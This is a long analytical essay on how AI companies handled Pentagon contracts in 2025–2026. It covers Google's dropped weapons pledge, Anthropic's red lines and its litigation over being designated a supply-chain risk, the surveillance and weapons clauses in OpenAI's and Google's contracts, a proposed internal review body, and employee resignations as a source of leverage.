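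Anthropic applied for the same competition. Dario Amodei objects to building language models into fully autonomous weapons, but the company judged that its proposal did not cross his red lines. The Pentagon selected other companies, including OpenAI, Palantir and xAI. How a company interprets its rules can matter as much as whether it has them. Google withdrew even though it had deleted its ban on weapons, while Anthropic applied with a narrower ban still in place.

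### The GPT-4 test in India

Microsoft and OpenAI once had a joint deployment safety board that was supposed to approve releases of OpenAI's most powerful models. In June 2024, The New York Times reported a claim by Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, that Microsoft had tested a version of its Bing search engine using the then-unreleased GPT-4 in India in late 2022 without the board's approval.

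Microsoft at first denied that Bing's tests in India had used GPT-4. It later confirmed that the tests, which were small, had used an early version of the model and that the safety board had not reviewed them beforehand. Microsoft said the board approved them afterwards.

OpenAI's directors seem to have learned of this by accident. According to the journalist Keach Hagey's 2025 biography of Sam Altman, an employee asked one of them about it as the director was leaving a six-hour board meeting in which nobody had raised it.

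The safety board had formal authority, but Microsoft had the model and the servers, so it could start a test without any action by the board. A review is harder to bypass if the product cannot run until the reviewers release it, for example because they hold a password or have to switch on the customer's account. Otherwise the committee has to trust the people it is supposed to check not to go ahead without its approval.

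### Ethics staff and product managers

Formal reviews are a small part of ethics work inside companies. Much of the work is trying to persuade colleagues earlier, while a product is still easy to change. *Walking the Walk of AI Ethics in Technology Companies* (2023), by Sanna Ali and colleagues, draws on interviews with people employed to do this work. They described three obstacles: their companies prioritised launching products, ethical problems were hard to express in the metrics managers used to set goals, and frequent reorganisations broke up the relationships they relied on for influence. Those who objected took a personal risk, especially if they came from a marginalised group.

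Ali and colleagues also found that ethicists spent much of their time bargaining with product managers, who decide what a team works on and when. In *Guardrails versus Gatekeepers*, Smith, Luka and colleagues (2026) interviewed 25 product managers in the United States, four-fifths of them in the technology industry, and surveyed 303 people in product-management roles in several countries.

Product managers saw themselves as guardrails who upheld standards set by their superiors, whereas colleagues tend to see them as gatekeepers who can stop a product. On their own initiative, the managers would take steps that required few resources, such as reviewing their team's work or protecting private data. They needed support from above for steps that required more, such as an audit or a delayed launch. Many were unsure what responsible AI required, or assumed that somebody else was responsible for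 it.

Some responsible practices were up to fourteen times more likely where leaders were committed and the company had principles. Smith and colleagues used logistic regression, which normally gives an odds ratio. If fourteen is an odds ratio and 30% of managers follow a practice without support, about 86% would follow it with support, which is slightly less than three times as many. The survey also can't show that leadership caused the difference, since careful managers may choose to work at careful companies. It covers people who use generative AI at work in any way, and few of them are likely to have handled a military contract.

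Still, the finding fits what happened at Google. Principles without executive support probably do little, and a middle manager who disagrees with the executives is unlikely to stop a large sale.

In April 2024, Google also moved the responsibility teams in its research division to DeepMind "to be closer to where the models are built and scaled" (Google, *Building for our AI future*). In August 2026, DIGITIMES's *Google moves AI safety team into global affairs in DeepMind overhaul* reported that Google was moving a responsibility team of about 90 people out of DeepMind and into the organisation that handles lobbying and public policy. Some inside the company worried that this would make the team less independent and less able to spot risks in new models.

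### Turner's proposed review body

Before Google signed the Pentagon contract, Alex Turner sent Hassabis a proposal for a review meant to withstand this kind of pressure. Turner has since published a generic version, *A red line and oversight Framework for government AI contracts*, which any company could use when selling to armies, police forces, intelligence services and immigration agencies.

The Framework combines two red lines with a committee to apply them. The first bars the company's AI from any system that selects and attacks targets, unless an identifiable person independently judges each attack. Pressing a button to approve recommendations that arrive too fast to evaluate does not count. Automatic defences against incoming weapons are exempt. The second bars customers from using the AI to turn bulk data into profiles or risk scores of people they have no specific reason to investigate.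 Bulk data includes data that a government has bought from a broker.

A seven-member Defense AI Review Body reviews any contract that might involve either red line before anyone signs it. If the body finds that a contract breaks a rule, it reports the violation to the company's chief scientist within two business days. The chief scientist or the chief executive must either begin to correct the problem or explain in writing why the company will go ahead. Contracts for translation, logistics and similar work can proceed at once, and the body reviews them later.

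The committee cannot block a contract. Most of the provisions are meant to make its advice hard to ignore and give the rest of the company few reasons to abolish it.

| Provision | Failure it is meant to prevent |
|---|---|
| Four members from AI research and one independent expert | People who profit from defence sales control the findings |
| Two members from the public-sector business, who step aside when their own team's deals come up | The sales side fights the whole scheme, or reviewers misunderstand defence contracts |
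| Ten business days for a review, with one extension of up to ten | Reviews drag on until customers leave and managers abolish the body |
| Only the chief scientist or chief executive may overrule a finding | A less senior manager quietly waves a contract through |
| A yearly count of overrulings, sent to all AI staff | Leaders ignore the advice at no cost |
| Thirty days' notice of any change to the body, with its unresolved findings | Leaders dissolve or weaken it quietly |
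| A protected budget, four full-time staff and a fifth of each member's working time | The body exists on paper but has no time to read contracts |
| No targeting or profiling on isolated networks | The company cannot see violations or suspend the service |
| Access to the government's legal reasoning under "all lawful use" terms | The company accepts the word "lawful" without knowing what it covers |

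Seven members working a fifth of their time equal 1.4 full-time jobs, so with the four staff the arrangement would need at least 5.4 full-time jobs, a tiny number for a company of Google's size. The delay is also modest, although Turner's summary of it as ten days is slightly low. With the extension, a review can take twenty business days, counted from when the reviewers have all the documents. If they miss the deadline, the contract can proceed.

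The yearly count would tell employees how many findings leaders had overruled and at what level, but not which contracts were involved or why, and it could come almost a year after a contract was signed. Another provision, which might matter more, would let anyone assigned to a government project ask whether it complied with the rules and get an answer within ten business days. If leaders had overruled a finding on that project, the employee could refuse to work on it without penalty. This would give engineers information they now mostly lack, while they could still act on it.

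Six of the seven members must agree to send an unresolved finding to a committee of the company's board, or five if the finding concerns targeting. The two public-sector members could therefore block a referral about surveillance by voting together. If both had stepped aside because their team negotiated the contract, only five voters would remain, and such a referral would be impossible unless the company lowered the threshold. Turner included the right to go to the board partly as something to give up in negotiations, which may be why the voting rules are rough.

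Turner also wanted the scheme to appeal to company lawyers. One of them would attend every discussion so that the company could claim attorney-client privilege and withhold the record from opponents in court. Judges may not accept this claim as readily as he hopes, because a lawyer's presence does not by itself make a business discussion privileged. But if the record stayed secret and a model contributed to an unlawful killing, the victim's family might never learn that the company's own reviewers had warned against the contract.

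The body would at first depend on the chief scientist, who appoints its members and can remove any of them with a written explanation. Turner had wanted Jeff Dean, then Google's chief scientist, to lead it. In August 2026 Dean left to start a company, and Hassabis took a chief scientist title along with his new role as DeepMind's chair, according to Axios' *Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis is stepping aside* (2026). Under Turner's draft, if the chief scientist leaves, the body's own chair takes over the chief scientist's powers, including the power to appoint members. If Google had adopted the Framework in the spring, that clause would have kept Hassabis, who had helped to announce the end of the weapons pledge, from controlling the body, at least for a time. The draft does not specify whether or when a new chief scientist would regain those powers.

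## Contract terms with governments and refusals to sell

Only the contract binds the customer, whatever a review committee decides. If the customer is a government, it can keep its work secret, rewrite some of the rules it operates under and punish a company that turns it down.

### What a contractual limit needs

Suppose a company sells a model to an immigration agency and wants to stop the agency from using it to track citizens at protests. The contract has to prohibit that use precisely enough that someone can test whether the agency has complied. The company also needs a way to discover a breach, such as a right to audit the agency's logs, and a way to stop the breach, such as a right to suspend the service or control over the filters that refuse certain requests. The agency must also lose something if it breaks the rule.

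Suppliers have weak remedies against the US government. Specialised boards and the Court of Federal Claims hear most contract disputes with it, and they generally award money rather than order an agency to stop doing something. A supplier would struggle to show a financial loss from improper surveillance, and the people under surveillance are not parties to the contract. Standard federal purchasing clauses let the government cancel a contract when it likes, but require the contractor to keep working while a dispute is pending. AI companies may have negotiated better terms, since the Pentagon also buys new technology through more flexible agreements.

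The wording of a restriction also affects whether it binds the customer. If a contract provides that the customer "shall not" use a model for surveillance, doing so is a breach. If the contract provides only that the model "is not intended for" surveillance, it describes the supplier's intention, and a customer who uses the model that way has broken no promise. "Should not" is a recommendation. The Federal Acquisition Regulation, the government's main purchasing rulebook, has long defined "shall" as imperative and "should" as an expected course of action that officials can depart from when it doesn't suit the circumstances. A judge might give "should not" some weight if the rest of the contract supported it, but a supplier could not rely on that.

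Even a contract term that says "shall not" achieves little if it prohibits only what is already illegal. "Any lawful use" clauses have this problem because they make the law the only limit, and the customer's own lawyers are usually the first to decide what the law allows.

### Anthropic's two red lines

The fullest public account of Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon is Judge Rita Lin's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), from the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California. (Like the Trump administration, the court papers call the Pentagon the Department of War.) American defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024. In July 2025 the Pentagon signed a two-year agreement with Anthropic worth up to $200 million.

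Anthropic's exceptions for government customers let the military use Claude for purposes such as offensive cyber operations and analyzing foreign intelligence. But its terms always prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. Anthropic could not enforce either ban technically, because it had no access to its models once the Pentagon had deployed them. A monitoring program gave each prompt a risk score, but the company could not see the scores and the program could not block anything.

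In *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War*, Amodei (2026) gave a different reason for each red line. He argued that the law on surveillance had fallen behind the technology, because the government can buy records of Americans' movements and web browsing without a warrant, and AI can assemble them into a detailed picture of anyone's life. He objected to fully autonomous weapons mainly because current models were too unreliable to select and attack targets without a human. He thought such weapons might eventually prove critical to national defence, and said the Pentagon had not accepted Anthropic's offer to work with it on their reliability.

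### The ultimatum of February 2026

In autumn 2025 Anthropic and the Pentagon discussed putting Claude on GenAI.mil, the Pentagon's platform for AI tools. Officials told Anthropic that it would have to remove every usage restriction and accept "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept the two red lines. On 9 January 2026 Pete Hegseth, the defence secretary, ordered officials to put "any lawful use" language into every contract for AI services, which left the negotiators little room to compromise. Amodei and the Pentagon's Emil Michael nevertheless exchanged drafts from December until early March.

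Hegseth met Amodei on 24 February. By Anthropic's account, which the government did not dispute, Hegseth praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called the company's concerns "understandable". He then gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept the Pentagon's terms. If it refused, he would either designate it a supply-chain risk or obtain Claude without restrictions under the Defense Production Act, which lets the government compel companies to meet defence needs. Amodei pointed out that these threats contradicted each other, since one treated Claude as a danger and the other as essential.

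Fortune (2026) reported that the Pentagon sent new contract language, which Anthropic said made "virtually no progress" on either red line. On 26 February Amodei publicly refused the demand and offered to help the military move to another supplier.

The next afternoon, more than an hour before the deadline, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, but gave the Pentagon and some other agencies six months to phase it out. Hegseth then announced the designation and forbade military contractors to do any business with Anthropic. Under those terms, a company that sold boots to the army could not have used Claude for its payroll. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the comments from Secretary of War Pete Hegseth* (2026), neither the Pentagon nor the White House had yet told the company directly where the negotiations stood.

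Anthropic received a formal letter on 4 March. That morning, Michael emailed Amodei about the latest draft contract and wrote that they were "very close".

### Two laws and two rulings

The Pentagon relied on two laws, and Anthropic had to challenge its use of each in a different court. The older law covers the risk that "an adversary" may sabotage or subvert a national security system. The other, the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018, covers the risk that "any person" may sabotage a product or "otherwise manipulate" how it works. Only the federal appeals court in Washington, the D.C. Circuit, can review decisions under the 2018 act.

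Anthropic filed both cases on 9 March. On 26 March, Lin suspended the measures before her, including Trump's order and Hegseth's ban on doing business with the company. On 8 April, the D.C. Circuit declined to suspend the designation under the 2018 act. According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, the judges did not want to manage the military's AI purchases during a war in order to spare one company a financial loss. MeriTalk reported that, as a result, the Pentagon could exclude Anthropic, and Pentagon contractors could not use Claude in their work for the department, but they could use it elsewhere and other agencies could keep buying it.

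On 27 August Lin ruled for Anthropic on almost every claim. She found that the government had punished the company for its public criticism, which violated the First Amendment, and had given it no chance to respond beforehand. Nobody at the Pentagon had recorded a supply-chain concern about Anthropic until the dispute became public. The official justification was a four-page memo that Michael wrote one business day after Hegseth announced the designation. He cited Anthropic's "increasingly hostile manner through the press" as one reason the risk had risen. Michael later declared that Anthropic might shut Claude off during an operation. The government dropped that argument when it became clear that the company had no access to deployed models, and argued instead that Anthropic might supply a "poisoned" update. Lin stressed that the Pentagon was free to choose another supplier.

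On 25 September the D.C. Circuit upheld the other designation by two votes to one in *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026). Judge Gregory Katsas wrote that the restrictions Anthropic trains into Claude had sometimes stopped it from doing what government users asked. A dispute over whether the contract allowed Claude's use in an overseas operation had also left the Pentagon unsure that the model would perform when needed. In his view, the Pentagon had excluded Anthropic for refusing an essential contract term, not for its opinions, so the company's free-speech claim failed.

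The majority also held that a supplier can be a risk without intending harm. It read "manipulate" as little more than skilful control, so what mattered was "*what* Anthropic does, not *why* Anthropic does it" (quoted in CCIA's *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities*, 2026). CCIA, a technology trade association, supported Anthropic in court. Judge Karen Henderson dissented. She thought Congress had meant deliberate subversion by deceptive means, and warned that the majority's reading would cover any contractor "willing and able to enforce contractual restrictions" that the Pentagon considered unreasonable.

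The judges split partly because the two laws are worded differently, and an American supplier fits "any person" more easily than "an adversary". On free speech, they disagreed about why the government had acted. Lin's account of the motive seems more convincing, because Michael put the company's public statements in his own memo and Hegseth had banned far more than the use of Claude in military systems. The evidence that Claude was unreliable also looks thin in her account. The refusals she describes happened at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, which was using the commercial version, and Anthropic worked with the government to fix the problem. An Anthropic executive had asked a software vendor about Claude's role in the overseas operation, but Amodei told the Pentagon before the designation that the company had no objection.

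On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case. In its petition, the company objected that the ruling gives the defence secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors (Bot Mutiny, *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label*, 2026). Morse considers a rehearing likely because the court has reversed rulings that sided with the executive in three major cases since 2018 (*The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, 2026). The request was still pending in mid-November, and the exclusion under the 2018 act remained in force.

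### The terms OpenAI and Google accepted

OpenAI reached its own agreement to supply AI for classified networks on 27 February, the day of Anthropic's deadline. It published several of the agreement's clauses in *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026). On 2 March, after critics attacked the clauses, it announced additional language on surveillance.

Google agreed to its terms with the Pentagon in April, as an amendment to an existing $200 million contract, according to eWeek's *Google's New Pentagon AI Deal Sparks Concern Over 'Irreparable Damage'*. The full terms are classified, and most of what outsiders know comes from one anonymous source who spoke to The Information. Engadget's *Google and the Pentagon sign classified deal* and Slashdot both summarised The Information's report. Winsome Marketing's company blog also describes the clause on filters.

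| Term | OpenAI, from its published text | Google, as reported |
|---|---|---|
| Permitted use | All lawful purposes | Any lawful government purpose |
| Veto | No clause published; OpenAI says it could terminate after a breach | No right to control or veto lawful operational decisions |
| Safety filters | OpenAI says it runs them on its own cloud, with full discretion | Google adjusts them at the government's request |
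| Surveillance | The system "shall not be intentionally used" for domestic surveillance of US persons, including through purchased data | The system "is not intended for, and should not be used for" domestic mass surveillance |
| Weapons | The system will not independently direct autonomous weapons where law or Pentagon policy requires human control | The system "is not intended for, and should not be used for" autonomous weapons without appropriate human oversight and control |

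OpenAI's surveillance clause improved considerably in March, when it was amended to expressly cover purchased data. The first version prohibited "unconstrained monitoring" of Americans' private information only to the extent that existing law did, so it didn't rule out the data purchases that worried Amodei. Astral Codex Ten's *All Lawful Use*, a guest post by anonymous readers who consulted an expert in national security law, warned that an AI model could use such data to score each citizen's presumed loyalty.

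Some gaps remain. The new ban applies to "intentional" and "deliberate" surveillance, but intelligence agencies often collect Americans' messages incidentally while tapping cables for foreigners' messages. The ban also begins with "consistent with applicable laws", which government lawyers could cite to argue that lawful monitoring is still allowed. OpenAI says the Pentagon affirmed that its intelligence agencies, such as the National Security Agency, will not use the service without a new agreement, but OpenAI did not publish a clause to that effect. The Intercept (2026) argued that the company's "muddled messaging" that week raised further doubts about what it would do for the government.

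OpenAI's weapons clause is much weaker because it prohibits only what law or Pentagon policy already prohibits. The main policy, Directive 3000.09, calls for "appropriate levels of human judgment" without defining "appropriate", and the Pentagon can rewrite it. OpenAI replies that its contract refers to the rules as they stand today. The contract does cite the directive with its 2023 date, but the general permission for "all lawful purposes" has no date, and the expert consulted for *All Lawful Use* doubted that the permitted uses would stay the same if the law changed. OpenAI also argues that fully autonomous weapons need a model on the device, whereas its models run only in the cloud. Running only in the cloud rules out some weapons, but a model in a data centre could steer a drone over a radio link, as a remote pilot does.

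OpenAI's better defence is that it can check how its models are used, because it runs the servers and filters and has staff with security clearances working with the military. It therefore claims to have more guardrails than Anthropic's earlier contract had. That is plausible for enforcement, since Anthropic had only its contract to rely on, but Anthropic's bans applied even to lawful uses. In a message to his staff, Amodei called OpenAI's safety layer "safety theater". Outsiders cannot tell who is right, because OpenAI has not published the clause that gives it control of the filters or explained what happens if a filter blocks something lawful. Under the D.C. Circuit's reading of the 2018 act, a supplier that can block lawful uses may be easier to designate as a risk.

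Google's reported terms restrict the Pentagon less than OpenAI's. The sentence on surveillance and weapons uses only the phrases "not intended" and "should not", and Axios' *Congress stalls on military AI as Google and the Pentagon strike deal* (2026) cites critics who say such language is not legally binding. Another clause denies Google a veto over lawful operations, which removes most of the remaining restriction because the contract never permitted unlawful ones. The phrase "without appropriate human oversight and control" is also ambiguous. It could apply to surveillance as well as weapons, in which case some mass surveillance would be acceptable as long as a person supervised it.

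Google called the agreement "a responsible approach to supporting national security", and its spokesperson described the limits on surveillance and weapons as a consensus between government and industry. If the Pentagon shares that view, a statement of common purpose may be enough while the consensus lasts. But a supplier needs a contract mainly in case the customer changes its mind, and Google has agreed to loosen its own filters if the Pentagon asks.

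### Whether a supplier should decide

The case for leaving lawful military uses to the government rests on accountability. Voters can remove a president, Congress can change the law or withhold money, and courts can review what officials do. Nobody elected Amodei, and his company's special shares make it hard for outsiders to replace the people in charge. Also, if suppliers can rule out autonomous weapons, a company with different politics could refuse to help defend an ally it disliked.

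Armies also need to know in advance that their tools will work. If every supplier attached its own rules, officers would have to remember which model they could use for which task, and a company might reinterpret a rule during a battle. Michael said Anthropic's leaders told him in December that the Pentagon would have to call them in real time for an exception to a red line. Lin found no evidence that Anthropic had sought any other role in operations, but a commander under missile attack can hardly wait for an executive's approval. Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling*, accepts that a company may criticise the government and decline its business, but objects to a supplier of essential technology keeping control over lawful military uses. Thayer works at the America First Policy Institute and filed a brief supporting the Pentagon.

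Anthropic's defenders reply that a company can refuse to sell something without taking command of the military. Amodei agreed that the military, not private companies, makes military decisions. A restriction in a contract does not change the government's legal powers, because the government can reject the terms and buy elsewhere or build its own model. Thayer and Lin both accept that much. A rule forcing companies to sell for every lawful purpose would also take away a freedom they have with other customers and require engineers to help build things they consider dangerous.

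They also reply that a "lawful" practice is not always one that elected representatives have considered and approved. Congress wrote the surveillance laws before AI could analyse purchased data in bulk, and the Pentagon itself wrote most of the rules specific to autonomous weapons. Jessica Tillipman, a procurement scholar quoted in George Washington University's *Media Tip Sheet* (2026), calls the current arrangement "regulation by contract" and doubts that it suits such questions. Supporters of the government's position could answer, correctly, that the remedy for outdated law is new law, but suppliers have to decide what to sell in the meantime, and Axios described Congress in April as stalled on military AI.

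The democratic argument is strong against a company that wants to approve individual operations, and fairly strong against one that changes its terms after the military has come to depend on its product. It is much weaker against a limit the customer knew about when it signed, as the Pentagon did in 2025. It is weakest on domestic surveillance, because voters may find it harder to hold officials to account if those officials can profile the whole electorate.

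### Retaliation and replacement

A company's refusal to sell prevents a use only if no other company supplies the product. If three rivals could do the job and each had an independent 50% chance of refusing, the chance that all three would refuse would be 12.5%. In practice their decisions aren't independent, because rivals watch each other. Publicly punishing the first company to refuse makes the others more likely to sign, while a refusal that did the company no harm might encourage them to refuse too.

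Hegseth told Amodei in February that other suppliers had never raised such concerns. By the end of April, Anthropic was the only major AI laboratory without a Pentagon deal, according to Axios, although the military was still using its models while the lawsuits continued. So the refusal did not deprive the Pentagon of capable AI, but it may have helped OpenAI obtain better terms. Anthropic had publicly explained the problem of purchased data, and critics then looked for that gap in OpenAI's contract. Users and staff protested, and within three days the Pentagon accepted a "shall not" clause covering purchased data. Google signed weaker terms in April, so the effect did not last, or at least did not spread.

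The punishment led more than a hundred corporate customers to contact Anthropic with doubts about working with it, and one partner switched to a rival's model for a contract with the Food and Drug Administration. Anthropic estimated that, if the measures stood in full, it could lose between half and all of its revenue from defence contractors and similar clients, and billions of dollars in 2026 alone. Lin's injunction prevented most of these losses. The government noted in court that Anthropic's valuation had risen, but Lin attributed the rise at least partly to the protection her order gave.

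Anthropic also had a product that officials still wanted. In April, after it announced Mythos, a new model useful for cybersecurity, senior White House officials discussed working with the company, and the National Security Agency reportedly began using the model. Such a technical lead gives a supplier some protection, even from a government that has just called it a threat.

The episode may still make other companies more cautious. Law360's *DC Circ. Anthropic Ruling Could Chill Contractor Speech* suggests that contractors may become more careful about publicising disputes with the Pentagon. Law360's *What Anthropic Security Ruling Means For Gov't Contractors*, written by lawyers, advises them to consider dropping Anthropic's products. A smaller supplier that couldn't afford two lawsuits and didn't have a model the government badly wanted would probably have agreed to the government's terms.

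## Resignations and threats to leave

A company that accepts a government's terms still needs people to build and improve the model, and some of them may refuse. In 2019 Demis Hassabis said that AI researchers "individually have a lot of power" because they were scarce. In 2026 hundreds of Google employees objected to the company's classified contract with the Pentagon. At least three people resigned partly or wholly because of the contract, and there has been no public sign that its terms have changed.

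### Where employees' bargaining power comes from

Belfield borrows a definition of bargaining power from the labour scholars Dau-Schmidt and Ellis, in which each side's power depends on how much it can make the other lose if they fail to agree, and on how well it can avoid or absorb its own losses. An engineer who could start an equally good job next week has strong bargaining power if the company would need a year to find a replacement.

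Dau-Schmidt and Ellis identify five factors that affect this balance: the company's product, how the company makes it, the structure of bargaining, the state of the economy, and employees' commitment to acting together. In 2020 Belfield thought that all except the structure of bargaining favoured AI staff.

The product helped the employees because it needed constant upkeep, and because bad publicity can hurt a company like Google, which depends on the public, more than Palantir, which sells to a few large clients. This is still true of consumer products, but governments have become important customers for AI, and the US government has shown that it will punish a supplier that rejects its terms.

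Highly skilled staff had bargaining power because companies could not easily replace them or operate with only a few people. Belfield expected this advantage to shrink if the work shifted from research towards routine implementation. He did not consider that AI might write the code itself, as it now often does. The labour market also favoured staff. Specialists with little industry experience could earn $300,000 to $500,000 a year. Belfield expected the supply of researchers to grow but could not tell whether demand would grow faster. Since then the market seems to have split. Layoffs have weakened the position of ordinary engineers, while companies still compete hard for a few leading researchers.

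Bargaining already favoured employers in 2020, since few technology workers had unions and many had signed non-disclosure agreements. Google staff have probably lost bargaining power since then. Laura Nolan, an engineer who resigned over Project Maven, said that Google closed many internal mailing lists and its internal social network after the Maven protests (*Employee revolt once forced Google to back off on military contracts*, Nolan 2026; the reporter is a different Nolan).

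Employees' commitment is harder to judge. Belfield cites a small British survey in which 16% of people working in AI had left a company over products they thought might harm society, compared with 5% of all technology workers. The 2026 protests at Google drew fewer people than the Maven protest, but a DeepMind researcher told Nolan that many colleagues didn't know about the Pentagon deal because Google had never clearly announced it.

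### When management gives in

A simple condition brings these factors together. Management yields when

*D* + *R* > *V* + *A*,

where *D* is the likely loss from departures, *R* is the cost to the company's reputation, *V* is the value of the deal and *A* is the cost of angering the customer. The likely loss *D* is the damage the departures would do, multiplied by the chance, in management's opinion, that the people threatening to leave will really go.

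The figures below are invented. In this example, a deal is worth $50 million in profit, and the customer could do $300 million of damage by cancelling other contracts or punishing the company.

| Invented figures, in millions of dollars | 100 ordinary engineers | One irreplaceable scientist |
|---|---|---|
| Damage if they all leave | 100 | 2,000 |
| Chance of leaving, in management's view | 30% | 20% |
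| Likely loss from departures (*D*) | 30 | 400 |
| Cost to reputation (*R*) | 40 | 40 |
| *D* + *R* | 70 | 440 |
| *V* + *A* | 350 | 350 |
| Management's choice | Sign the deal | Give in |

Even if management were certain that all 100 engineers would leave, the total loss would be only $140 million. If each engineer had a 30% chance of leaving, more than 1,000 would have to threaten to leave before the company gave in. The scientist's departure would do so much damage because it would delay the company's next model, and a person who knows what to try next is harder to replace than a few hundred thousand lines of code.

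Whether the engineers win depends heavily on *A*. If the customer would simply buy elsewhere, the right-hand side falls to $50 million and the same 100 engineers win. *A* may be the main difference between 2018 and 2026. The $200 million ceiling on Google's Pentagon contract is well under 0.1% of Alphabet's annual revenue, so the money alone can hardly explain the company's determination. But Google signed the contract two months after the government tried to cut Anthropic off from every military contractor.

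The condition leaves out the effect of giving in on later demands. Managers who give in once may face another demand next month, so they may hold firm even when yielding would hurt the company less this time. The condition also leaves out compromises, such as paying the scientist more to stay or promising a review.

### Credible threats and waiting for others

Management's estimate of the chance that someone will leave matters as much as the damage their leaving would do. If managers thought the scientist in the example had only a 10% chance of leaving, *D* would fall to $200 million and the company would sign. People have a lot to lose by quitting, and managers know that some threaten to resign and then stay. A threat is easier to believe from someone who has another job offer or enough savings, and who has publicly named a condition that would be embarrassing to abandon. The threat also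 has to come before the company signs, because afterwards the company would have to break a contract to satisfy the person.

Someone who resigns alone gives up a job, while any benefit goes to everyone who objected, including those who stayed. Many people would therefore leave only if enough others did. In a group of ten researchers, suppose the first will quit whatever happens, the second will quit if one other person has, the third if two have, and so on. All ten will leave. But if the first researcher changes jobs for family reasons before the dispute begins, nobody else will quit, even though the other nine object just as strongly. The sociologist Mark Granovetter analysed chains of this kind in the 1970s.

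People can reduce the risk of resigning or threatening to leave by agreeing to act only if a set number of others do, or by arranging to move to a new employer together. OpenAI's staff had both a joint letter and an offer of jobs at Microsoft when they threatened to resign in 2023.

### Alex Turner's campaign at Google DeepMind

Turner tried to solve both problems by finding one person whose departure would be enough. His essay *I tried to stop Google DeepMind's Pentagon deal. Then I quit* traces the campaign to January 2026, when officers of the Department of Homeland Security killed at least two people. He learned that Google sold cloud services to the agencies involved and wanted the company to stop. When the Pentagon began pressing AI companies for unrestricted terms, he turned to preventing a military deal. Most of what follows is his account, and the other people in it might describe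 the events differently.

Turner assumed that Google would not care if 100 research engineers quit. He thought ten people who were hard to replace might be enough, and then settled on Jeff Dean, Google's chief scientist, its 30th employee and a co-lead of the Gemini project. Dean had publicly condemned one of the January killings. In 2018 he had also signed a pledge not to take part in or support the development or use of lethal autonomous weapons. Turner therefore thought Dean had already promised to leave if Google signed an unrestricted deal.

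Relying on one person had another advantage. Turner expected that management could break up a larger group by offering its most senior members bonuses to stay, perhaps $15 million each. The others would no longer know who was still committed, and would stay too.

Turner still wanted Dean to feel supported. On 26 February, the day before the Pentagon's deadline for Anthropic, he posted in a DeepMind discussion channel, urging the company to stand with its competitor. More than 125 colleagues reacted with a heart. Turner noted their names and approached them privately about a petition addressed to Dean. About 250 people in DeepMind and Google's research division signed it within a day or two. Several senior employees indicated that they would take a firm stand if Dean did.

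In March, Dean signed a legal brief supporting Anthropic's case against the Pentagon, after Turner contacted him. The New York Times reported that month that the signatures from Google staff had added to some Pentagon officials' doubts about the company, because they remembered Maven and feared that Google might agree to a deal and then back out. Staff dissent can therefore make a supplier look unreliable and delay a contract, even if management ignores it. Other people have given some support to this part of Turner's story, although nobody has shown how long any delay lasted.

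On 17 March Turner had lunch with Dean and brought his proposed 25-page Framework. He wanted Dean to have something specific to ask for, since a general objection might get only a vague promise. Dean did not take up the suggestion that he lead the review body, and Turner has kept the rest of the conversation private. Hassabis then referred Turner to senior policy staff. Some of their junior colleagues liked the Framework but told Turner an answer would take months. The senior staff never sent him an assessment.

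News of the signed deal broke on 27 April. Turner heard about it at 11.45 that night in a group chat. He found he could no longer do his work, and he left on 9 June without another job.

Turner guesses that Dean never threatened to leave, because the contract would otherwise contain at least some binding limits. The lack of limits doesn't show this, since Google would have signed the same contract if its leaders had doubted Dean's threat, or had feared the government's reaction more than his departure. Dean may also have thought that supplying a general-purpose model did not break a pledge about weapons. Turner makes a stronger, broader argument that if people who signed the pledge stay and say nothing when the company sells without limits, managers and customers will take the signers' next commitment less seriously.

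### Jeff Dean's departure

On 5 August, Dean announced that he was leaving Google after 27 years. He was starting Discovery Loop, a public benefit corporation in which Google would invest, according to Axios. Sundar Pichai said the parting was on good terms, according to SiliconANGLE's *Google reveals big shakeup in its AI teams as Jeff Dean leaves* (2026). No public evidence connects his departure with the Pentagon contract, and Turner, who praised Dean for honouring the 2018 pledge, acknowledged that he knew of none. Dean may have had other reasons to leave, since Nolan describes stalled models, missed deadlines and exhausted staff at DeepMind that summer.

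Three well-known colleagues joined Dean as founders. One was Oriol Vinyals, Dean's co-lead on Gemini, so Gemini lost both of its co-leads on the same day (The Next Web, *Google named the new boss of Gemini 4*). Alphabet's shares fell by more than 4%, or by around 5% according to Fortune (2026). Alphabet was worth more than $3 trillion, so a 4% fall is over $120 billion, at least 600 times the maximum value of the Pentagon contract.

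That comparison exaggerates Dean's value to the company, because investors were also reacting to Hassabis's move from chief executive to chair, and share prices often recover. But it suggests that Turner was right to look for leverage among a handful of people. If Dean did object to the contract, his departure put no visible pressure on anyone to change it. He left three months after Google signed it and made no public complaint, and Google invested in his new company.

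### Other resignations

The resignations over Maven in 2018 are the best-known success. The Week's *Project Maven* relayed a report that about a dozen employees had left, while more than 4,000 had signed a petition. Google then decided not to renew the contract. The departures probably helped keep the story in the news, but those who left were a tiny fraction of Google's staff, and it is impossible to separate their effect from the effects of the petition and the press coverage.

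At OpenAI, at least one senior employee resigned over the Pentagon agreement of February 2026, according to Nolan. Sam Altman later apologised for a deal that had looked "sloppy and opportunistic". Here too, the resignation was one pressure among several, since other staff protested and customers boycotted ChatGPT. The agreement gained a firmer surveillance clause in March, which at least shows that a company can reopen terms it has just accepted if the customer is willing.

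As far as outsiders know, fewer people left Google over this contract than over Maven. In June, Collins (2026) reported in *'Google Management Has Lost Its Moral Compass'* that René Mayrhofer, a Google director who worked on Android security, had resigned over the company's military AI contracts. Turner said at the time that he knew of nobody else who had left over the deal.

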